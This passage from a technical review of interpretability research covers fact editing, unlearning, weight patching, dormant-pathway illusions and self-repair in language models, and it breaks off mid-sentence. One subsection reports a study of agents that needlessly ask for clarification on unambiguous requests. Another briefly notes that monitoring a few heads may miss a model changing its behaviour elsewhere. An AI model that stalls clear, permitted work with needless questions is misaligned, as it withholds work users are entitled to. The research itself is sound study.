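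Editing at the lookup stage had the largest advantage when the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used. Models edited at that stage chose the new sport more often than any others, by over 40 percentage points. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Retraining on half of the changed athletes restored up to 63% of the original facts about the rest, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup stage.

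The advantage didn't extend to every task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete who played, say, basketball, most localisations did about equally well. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, which confirmed the earlier criticism of tracing. These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the rewrite score measures whether an edit works on the prompt used to make it, and Guo and colleagues found their largest differences on other kinds of prompt.

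Their results also do not fully support using activation patching to guide edits. For the sports facts, the successful localisation came from probes, which only observe activations. For CounterFact, it came from a version of patching that counted only effects passing through components the researchers had already identified.

### Unlearning from a known location

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared choosing weights at random with three published methods for locating the relevant ones. They let unlearning change only 10% of the value vectors, which an MLP's neurons add to the residual stream in proportion to their activations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on facts about invented authors. In both models, the random choice balanced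 forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods.

This could just mean that the three methods pick the wrong location. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues chose the location themselves. They trained a model on the facts to keep, using all its weights, and then trained the facts to forget into a random 10% of the value vectors. During unlearning, they updated either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning algorithms, two models and two measures, they found no significant difference between the two choices (every p-value was above 0.3). With one algorithm on Llama, updating the vectors that had been trained on the facts to forget scored 0.619, and updating the others scored 0.625.

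Lee and colleagues also trained each region directly to reproduce the MLP outputs that the model produced before it learned the unwanted facts. The wrong region matched those outputs about as closely as the right one. They infer that there may be no unique set of weights that an unlearning method has to change.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They inserted the personal data of invented people into OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the data in the models' answers but changed mostly the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the data. A simple gradient-based method that was given the locations of the right weights erased the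 data well and resisted the attacks.

Two differences in design may explain the conflict. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the facts to keep had shaped all the weights, including the target region, so updating the right region could still damage those facts. Boglioni and colleagues stored the data to keep and the data to forget in separate weights, which makes knowing the location more useful. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten data would resurface, whereas Lee and colleagues measured only the balance between forgetting and retention. Guo and colleagues likewise found that location mattered most when they tested how well an edit held up.

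Neither experiment shows that activation patching can find the right weights, because the researchers chose the location in advance in both. Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% or 10% of the network, so a fact learned that way may not have nearly as clear a location.

Evidence from knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training is more encouraging, though limited. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares causally located modules with random sets of the same size on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. For small and moderate sets, changing the located modules generally reduced accuracy much more than changing the random ones. The gap narrowed in several cases with larger sets, because a large random set is likely to include some relevant modules. This may partly explain why random choices did so well for Lee and colleagues, although they selected value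 vectors rather than whole modules.

*CLUE* (2025) also reports gains in both forgetting and retention, which it attributes to more precisely locating the neurons to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) is more cautious and treats localisation as one input to choosing which weights to edit, a choice that may need to change as unlearning proceeds.

### Transplanting weights between models

A weight edit found by optimisation cannot show which weights a behaviour came from, because the edit may produce the behaviour in a new way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, avoid this problem by taking the new weights from an existing model. They start with a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the base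 model becomes more like the tuned one.

To measure closeness they use a direction in the residual stream. They average the difference between the tuned model's activations on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it, and call the result $v$. They take $v$ from the layer where steering with it best restores the behaviour in the base model. $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s activation at that layer on prompt $x$. The score of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

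$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

For comparison, they also patched activations between the two models. They ran both models on the same prompt, replaced one component's activation in the base model with its activation in the tuned model, and scored the result in the same way as before. This comparison is unusually clean because the prompt and scoring are identical and only the level of intervention differs.

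The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, each with its tuned counterpart. Sun and colleagues took six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check: avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put the answer in quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and write in capital letters.

The two methods ranked the model's parts quite differently. In the capital-letters task, the one analysed most closely, activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour in the tuned model, but transferring them to the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons destroyed the behaviour, and transferring them recovered much of it. No single neuron was responsible, and performance collapsed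 abruptly once enough of them were ablated.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different stages of one mechanism. On this reading, early neurons carry what the model learned in tuning, middle-layer heads gather and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. To test the link between the first two stages, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced which earlier neurons supply them. They then measured what share of the traced neurons weight patching had also found, averaged here over the six tasks:

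| Model | Best head | Top 5 heads | All 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The overlap for the best head ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 across tasks and models. These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two unrelated short lists would share almost none. But these two lists are related, because the tracing score and the approximation that Sun and colleagues used to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply each neuron's weight change by a gradient. A neuron whose weights changed a lot in tuning is therefore more likely to appear on both lists.

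A little algebra makes the idea of stages more convincing. Let $f(h; W)$ be the output of a component with weights $W$ when it receives the state $h$ from earlier layers. The two interventions replace the base model's output $f(h_{\text{base}}; W_{\text{base}})$ with

$$\text{activation patch: } f(h_{\text{tuned}}; W_{\text{tuned}}) \qquad \text{weight patch: } f(h_{\text{base}}; W_{\text{tuned}})$$

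The activation patch carries over the effects of tuning on earlier layers as well as on the component itself, while the weight patch carries over only the component's own change. In the first layer the two patches are nearly the same, since both models receive the same tokens. A middle-layer head whose weights hardly changed can still have a high activation score because its input changed. The two rankings should therefore differ in any model where tuning alters the early layers and later layers pass the change on.

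Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by transplanting weights to restore a set of components, which gave an advantage to methods that rank components by their weights. For heads, they transplanted only two of the four weight matrices, because heads in some models share the other two, so a head's score leaves out any change in those. For neurons, the exact calculation would have taken about 20 days on the largest model, compared with 28 seconds for the approximation. The two methods agreed on only about half of that model's top 1,000 neurons, compared with 80% in the smallest model.

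The choice of paired models also limits what the method can find. Weight patching measures a difference between two models, as activation patching measures a difference between two inputs, so an ability that both models have in the same weights gets no score. The early neurons may only trigger an ability that the base model already had. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit by defining a source relative to the pair of models and to the size of the parts they transplant.

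They also dropped the other IFEval tasks because the directions they extracted for those tasks were too weak to use. The division into stages may therefore hold only for instructions that a single direction can represent.

There is some evidence that the weight-based ranking is useful in practice. Transplanting only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models consistently restored more of the behaviour when weight patching had selected them than when activation patching had.

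### Fine-tuning only the located layers

An engineer may care more about where to train a correction than about where a behaviour came from. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested whether it helps to fine-tune only the layers picked out by an intervention on activations. Their models acted as agents in a small artificial workspace. When told to "ship the Sam draft", a model would often ask which draft the user meant, even though there was only one such draft. Four of the five model families asked for clarification on more than 80% of unambiguous requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%.

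They trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask, and used it to find a direction in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Changing the activation along this direction at one layer made the model act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of held-out cases, depending on the family. Random directions almost never did. But reaching these rates required pushing the activation well past its usual value in runs where the model acts. Moving it only to that value changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four families and 75% in Phi-4.

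Zavattari and colleagues then trained two LoRAs for each model on the same corrections. A LoRA is a small set of additional weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. One of the two LoRAs covered only a band of layers around the located site, and the other covered all layers. To pass, a LoRA had to at least halve both the number of times an overseer stepped in and the total cost of oversight. It also had to keep the model's score on a general test within 5 points and lose at most 10 of about 100 justified questions. The table shows how many complete repetitions of the experiment passed.

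| Model | Located band only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (too few justified questions) |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 (never asked) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 (too few justified questions) | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 (almost stopped asking in two) | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, restricted training succeeded every time and unrestricted training failed every time. In the other models, unrestricted training was the safer choice. The researchers tried to predict which would work better. Their first rule used the angle between the direction for asking and a direction for a general style of asking questions. The two directions were almost at right angles in Qwen and overlapped considerably in gemma. By this rule, restricted training should have worked in OLMo-3, where the directions were even closer to a right angle than in Qwen, but it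 failed.

The second rule was that restricted training works only if the located site is late in the network. The two rules made different predictions for Phi-4: the first predicted success, and the second predicted that the model would ask too few justified questions. In the test run, the model still asked enough justified questions, but the cost of oversight fell by only 28%, so both rules were wrong. Zavattari and colleagues had agreed in advance to limit how many rules they would try, and did not propose a third.

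Five families is a small sample, and the researchers had to screen thirteen to find them, because a model qualified only if it sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. The OLMo-3 result is also a weaker test than it seems, because the restricted LoRA covered layers 13 to 20, but a stricter procedure the researchers adopted later placed the best site at layer 21.

The band in the main comparison also differs from the full network in both size and position. In Qwen it contained 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers. When Zavattari and colleagues varied the width of the band in gemma, the model could not learn the correction with three layers. With 8 to 12 layers it learned never to ask, and it learned to ask when the request was ambiguous and act when it was clear only with 18 of its 26 layers. The activation experiment had located the decision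 at a single layer, but it did not show how many layers the model needed to learn a better one.

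## Does a successful representation edit show what the model normally uses?

When Zavattari and colleagues moved one activation along one direction, their models usually acted instead of asking for clarification. This shows that the edit can change the behaviour, but not that the models use this direction when nobody intervenes. The edit may produce the behaviour by a different route from the one the unedited network uses, because a network may contain several routes to the same answer, including dormant pathways.

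### A direction that works inside an MLP that does not

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that replacing one direction of an MLP's activations can change a model's answer even though replacing all of them does not. Patching along a direction gives the activation $h$ the same coordinate along a unit vector $v$ as the activation on a second input:

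$$h' = h + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output only if the two activations differ along $v$ and the rest of the network responds to $v$. But these two properties can come from two unrelated directions that $v$ combines. One is a disconnected direction, which varies between the inputs but affects nothing later in the network. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. If $v$ lies halfway between them, the patch takes the difference along the disconnected direction and adds part of it along the dormant one.

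Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. To see the link with a transformer, suppose that the first two units are an MLP and the third is the residual stream that bypasses it. The network runs on input 1 and takes some of its values from a run on input 5:

| What takes its value from the run on 5 | Hidden units | Output |
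|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole MLP (first and second units) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch along the diagonal direction adds 2 to each of the first two units, which raises the output by 4 through the second unit's weight. An experimenter who tried only this patch would conclude that the MLP does the copying, although the signal normally travels through the third unit.

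Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The name movers' attention depends on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the S-inhibition heads supply that information through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies on the path between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the intended answer.

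The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names, and each patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names, measured on names and sentences not used to train DAS. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
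|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect its output, and most of the learned direction's effect depended on those dimensions. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as disconnected if it didn't affect the name movers' queries.

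They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect one in any MLP between two communicating components. The MLP's activations vary with the signal because it reads the residual stream. Its output matrix can write in any direction, so some change to those activations will imitate the signal.

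Alternatively, the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel on ordinary inputs, and patching along one direction might separate them. The experiments do not rule this out, but Makelov and colleagues think it less likely, partly because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common across layers.

### The link to fact editing

The same geometry may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Let $W$ be the MLP's output matrix and $s$ the difference $v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h$. Patching along $v$ adds $sWv$ to the MLP's output, and a rank-one weight edit $W' = W + ab^\top$ adds $a(b^\top h)$. If $a = sWv$ and $b^\top h = 1$, the two additions are equal at the patched token. The weight edit also affects all the other tokens, but Makelov and colleagues found that it changed the predictions in almost the same way as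 the patch.

They tested such patches on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction made the model give the other subject's answer, but this effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also approximated ROME's weight edits by intervening on activations along a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35, but without the disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

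A fact edit that works through a dormant pathway can still be a good edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success does not show that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but object to calling it an illusion. They mainly argue that a direction the network plainly uses can fail the test. In the copying network, that direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and putting this vector into the patching formula raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

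That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would weaken the effect further, but it actually strengthens the effect. The rescaled test isn't informative here either, because the network has a single output. Removing the ignored part of any direction that affects the output leaves a vector along the same line, so the diagonal direction also passes. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound. In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

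The reply's criticisms of the evidence are stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They got about the same figure themselves, compared with 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They also point out that the share of the logit difference removed by a patch can mislead. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the difference is gone, but the model still prefers the same answer. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

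The experiment on facts has a different weakness, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction might mean only "return the other answer" and would probably not work for other facts. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply, so the two groups disagree less than the titles suggest.

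The choice of word matters little when deciding whether a successful edit shows what the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as discoveries about latent causal structure, or what the network can do under intervention. Even on that view, a successful edit doesn't show what the network does without intervention, and on ordinary IOI prompts the layer-8 MLP contributes almost nothing.

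### Random heads work as well

Even an edit that avoids dormant pathways may not identify a unique direction or location in the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors steered two models equally well on five traits. The vectors changed behaviour as intended, so this limits only claims about what a particular vector represents.

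Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the choice of where to edit. They began with inference-time intervention, a published steering method that trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true from false answers, then steers the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They multiplied the truthfulness score by the informativeness score, so that a model could not do well by giving noncommittal answers.

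With the method's own steering vectors, editing the 16 heads chosen by probing worked much better than editing random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors, so a head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor vector. The chosen heads may therefore have done better because their vectors were better, rather than because truthfulness resides in them.

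To separate the two, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They trained a restricted LoRA to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in a layer, the edit changes the residual stream from $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a^\top o)\sum_{i \in S} W_i b_i$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_i$ is the matrix through which head $i$ writes to the stream, and training sets $a$ and $b_i$. The standard of comparison was the same kind of training without any restriction on the heads.

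Optimised edits at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as unrestricted training, but in many cases optimised edits at the random heads that had failed before did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Edits at five of them matched unrestricted training, and none of those five heads had a highly accurate probe.

A single-head edit writes only through the chosen head's matrix, but its strength $a^\top o$ depends on the outputs of every head in the layer, so it can use information from the other heads. The other 19 heads also fell short, so location still matters for how well an edit works. But if several unrelated locations work equally well, success at one of them can't show that the model represents truthfulness there.

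The probed heads may still be special, because editing them gave slightly better results on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than by the text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, but they don't consider the result rigorous evidence of this. They tested one behaviour in one model, which is enough to show that the inference can fail but not to estimate how often it does.

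### States the network never reaches on its own

Even simple edits, which have less freedom than optimised ones, can move a network into states that no input produces. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that exhaustively patching coordinates produces points outside the natural range for almost any shape that range can have. They also found such divergence in practice when they used DAS, added the average difference between two classes, or replaced activations with approximate reconstructions.

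Divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it, as it does when the change lies entirely in a disconnected direction. It is harmful if it switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example has three ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and the network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. The third unit calculates

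$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero on every natural input. One input of class B has the activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit then outputs 0.5, the other two output nothing, and the network chooses A. The edit succeeds entirely through a unit that class A never uses. The same edit also moves the network's other class-B input to A, but it does so through the first unit, which some natural A inputs do use. One steering vector can thus work by the normal mechanism on one input and by a hidden pathway on another.

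Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the researcher's claim. The third unit works as well as any other if the researcher only wants to control the answer, but using it undermines the claim that the edit reveals how the network recognises class A. Grant and colleagues also show that an apparently successful edit can change behaviour in a context the experimenter did not test. They reduced divergence by adding a training penalty for intervened states far from natural ones, but this does not guarantee that the remaining edits avoid hidden pathways.

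### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model nobody knows which successful edits worked by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for a person such as a king. Each planted unit computes

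$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top z - b)$$

where $z$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u^\top z$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and can fire only when an intervention pushes $z$ further than they do.

Some planted units wrote directly to the output. Others drove one existing neuron, or 64 of them. The hardest kind drove 128 neurons while keeping each within its natural range, so only the combination of their values was abnormal. Liu and Chen tested whether an edit had used the planted route by switching the route off and checking whether the answer changed back.

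In Liu and Chen's tests, an edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor way to detect edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored distance measures by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher distance score than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. A plausible reason is that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, these measures never scored above 0.62.

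Their alternative looks at the layers after the edit. It runs the network again while forcing every later MLP neuron to stay within the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}$$

Hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. These scores are partly a result of the design, because clamping a planted silent unit to its natural range switches it off. Liu and Chen had defined a wrong-mechanism success in almost the same way.

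The pathways that stay within range are a fairer test, and HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards natural combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but it was still at chance for pronouns in Qwen (0.48).

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. The table gives the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision, across the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range.

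| Model | Pronouns | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Training finds whichever route changes the answer most easily, so the planted pathways mattered less where the model's own signal was strong, as in GPT-2 on agreement. Liu and Chen also tested a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the 32 main directions of variation in the activations or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. On pronouns, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. They then tried penalizing abnormal activity in later layers, but only in GPT-2. For ordinary DAS, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. For restricted DAS, it made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining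 ones still relied on planted pathways.

These results show what optimisation does when a convenient pathway exists, but they don't measure how often real models have one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical natural margin under clamping. Even when DAS had to avoid the main direction of variation and its own usual direction in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successful interventions lost that much. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the directions DAS had to avoid.

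Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no ground truth for an unmodified model, and because clamping can exaggerate the dependence if later layers compensate.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism, because the threshold can miss them. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of these successes when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. It also ignores routes through attention heads. Both studies used GPT-2 on the IOI task, but the low rates don't contradict Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen edited the residual stream and the dormant pathway was inside an MLP. An MLP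 edit that writes a normal-looking signal to the stream might leave every later neuron within its usual range.

### Evidence of normal use

Like a successful patch, a successful edit shows only sufficiency. That is enough for steering a model, provided the edit also works on new inputs. Monitoring truthfulness by watching 16 heads also requires knowing that the unedited model uses those heads and that no other heads could do the same job. Otherwise, the model could change its behaviour while the 16 heads stayed the same.

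There is better evidence that the model normally uses the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found on the IOI task. The direction still had its effect after they removed its disconnected part, and patching the whole stream at that point worked too. The S-inhibition heads write along it. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Its location strengthens the evidence, because an earlier signal at the last token can bypass an MLP but can't bypass a patch to the residual stream. They could make most of these checks only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads send the signal and which receive it.

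## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Gong, Lu and colleagues calculated in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that the three name movers in the IOI circuit directly add 2.52 to GPT-2 small's logit difference, which averaged 2.57 on their prompts. But removing all three lowered the difference by only 0.28, so an experimenter who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the heads hardly matter.

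### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues described the first known case in 2022. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little to the answer began to copy the name. The paper calls these heads backup name movers. The ablated model therefore uses a different circuit to produce the answer than the intact model does.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar a year later in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance on factual prompts in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The second was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect,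 although it should have been at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of their usual input.

In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to a token's logit. Some later MLPs that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, might explain such resilience, but this model was trained without it.

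Both kinds of change also occur in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the circuit's self-repair to two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which normally lower the logit of the name that the name movers copy. Other heads, which have no large negative effect in the intact model, start to support the right name only after the ablation.

### Several sources of repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked beyond narrow tasks by removing individual heads while models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

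$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of this behavior, and they identified two mechanisms.

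The first involves LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the model calculates the logits. A helpful head often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. Dividing by a smaller factor makes the other contributions larger, even if no later head or MLP has changed its output. This rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

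The second reason is anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often produced much of the repair in this way, but different prompts involved different neurons.

Ablation can therefore understate a component's importance even when done correctly. Rushing and Nanda think this is less serious for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out after partial repair, but borderline ones may be misclassified.

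### Removing the backups as well

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight known backups separately and together. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in each case.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The model can still do the task when either group is removed alone, but removing both reduces performance by almost twice as much as the two separate removals combined. To check that the backups respond to the ablation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone.

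The backups account for only part of the repair. When the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39.

Backups are harder to find in a model that nobody has mapped. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. It scored 0.941 at distinguishing the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.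 When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score averaged about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

The ranking's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. In twelve tests on several groups of heads, it agreed only weakly with the amount of repair measured by freezing each head (mean rank correlation 0.12).

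### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent repair is an opposition that was present before the ablation. A normal ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. Ahmad et al. therefore varied the signal gradually.

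They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" differs from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model they found a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set it to

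$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it has the same value for both statements, so its signal about the verdict is gone, and at −1 it has its partner's value, so the signal is inverted.

In an ordinary ablation, the experimenter does not choose the dose on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 3 removes the signal. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than inverts the signal, and +1.5 on the false one, which strengthens it. Mean ablation can also fall outside the range from −1 to +1, as it did on 40% of prompt pairs for the name mover L9H6 in GPT-2 small.

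Ahmad and colleagues then measured what individual directions downstream of the core contribute at each dose. Most of these directions are the outputs of single MLP neurons. With the core held at dose $\lambda$, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the same dose, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that it follows a straight line:

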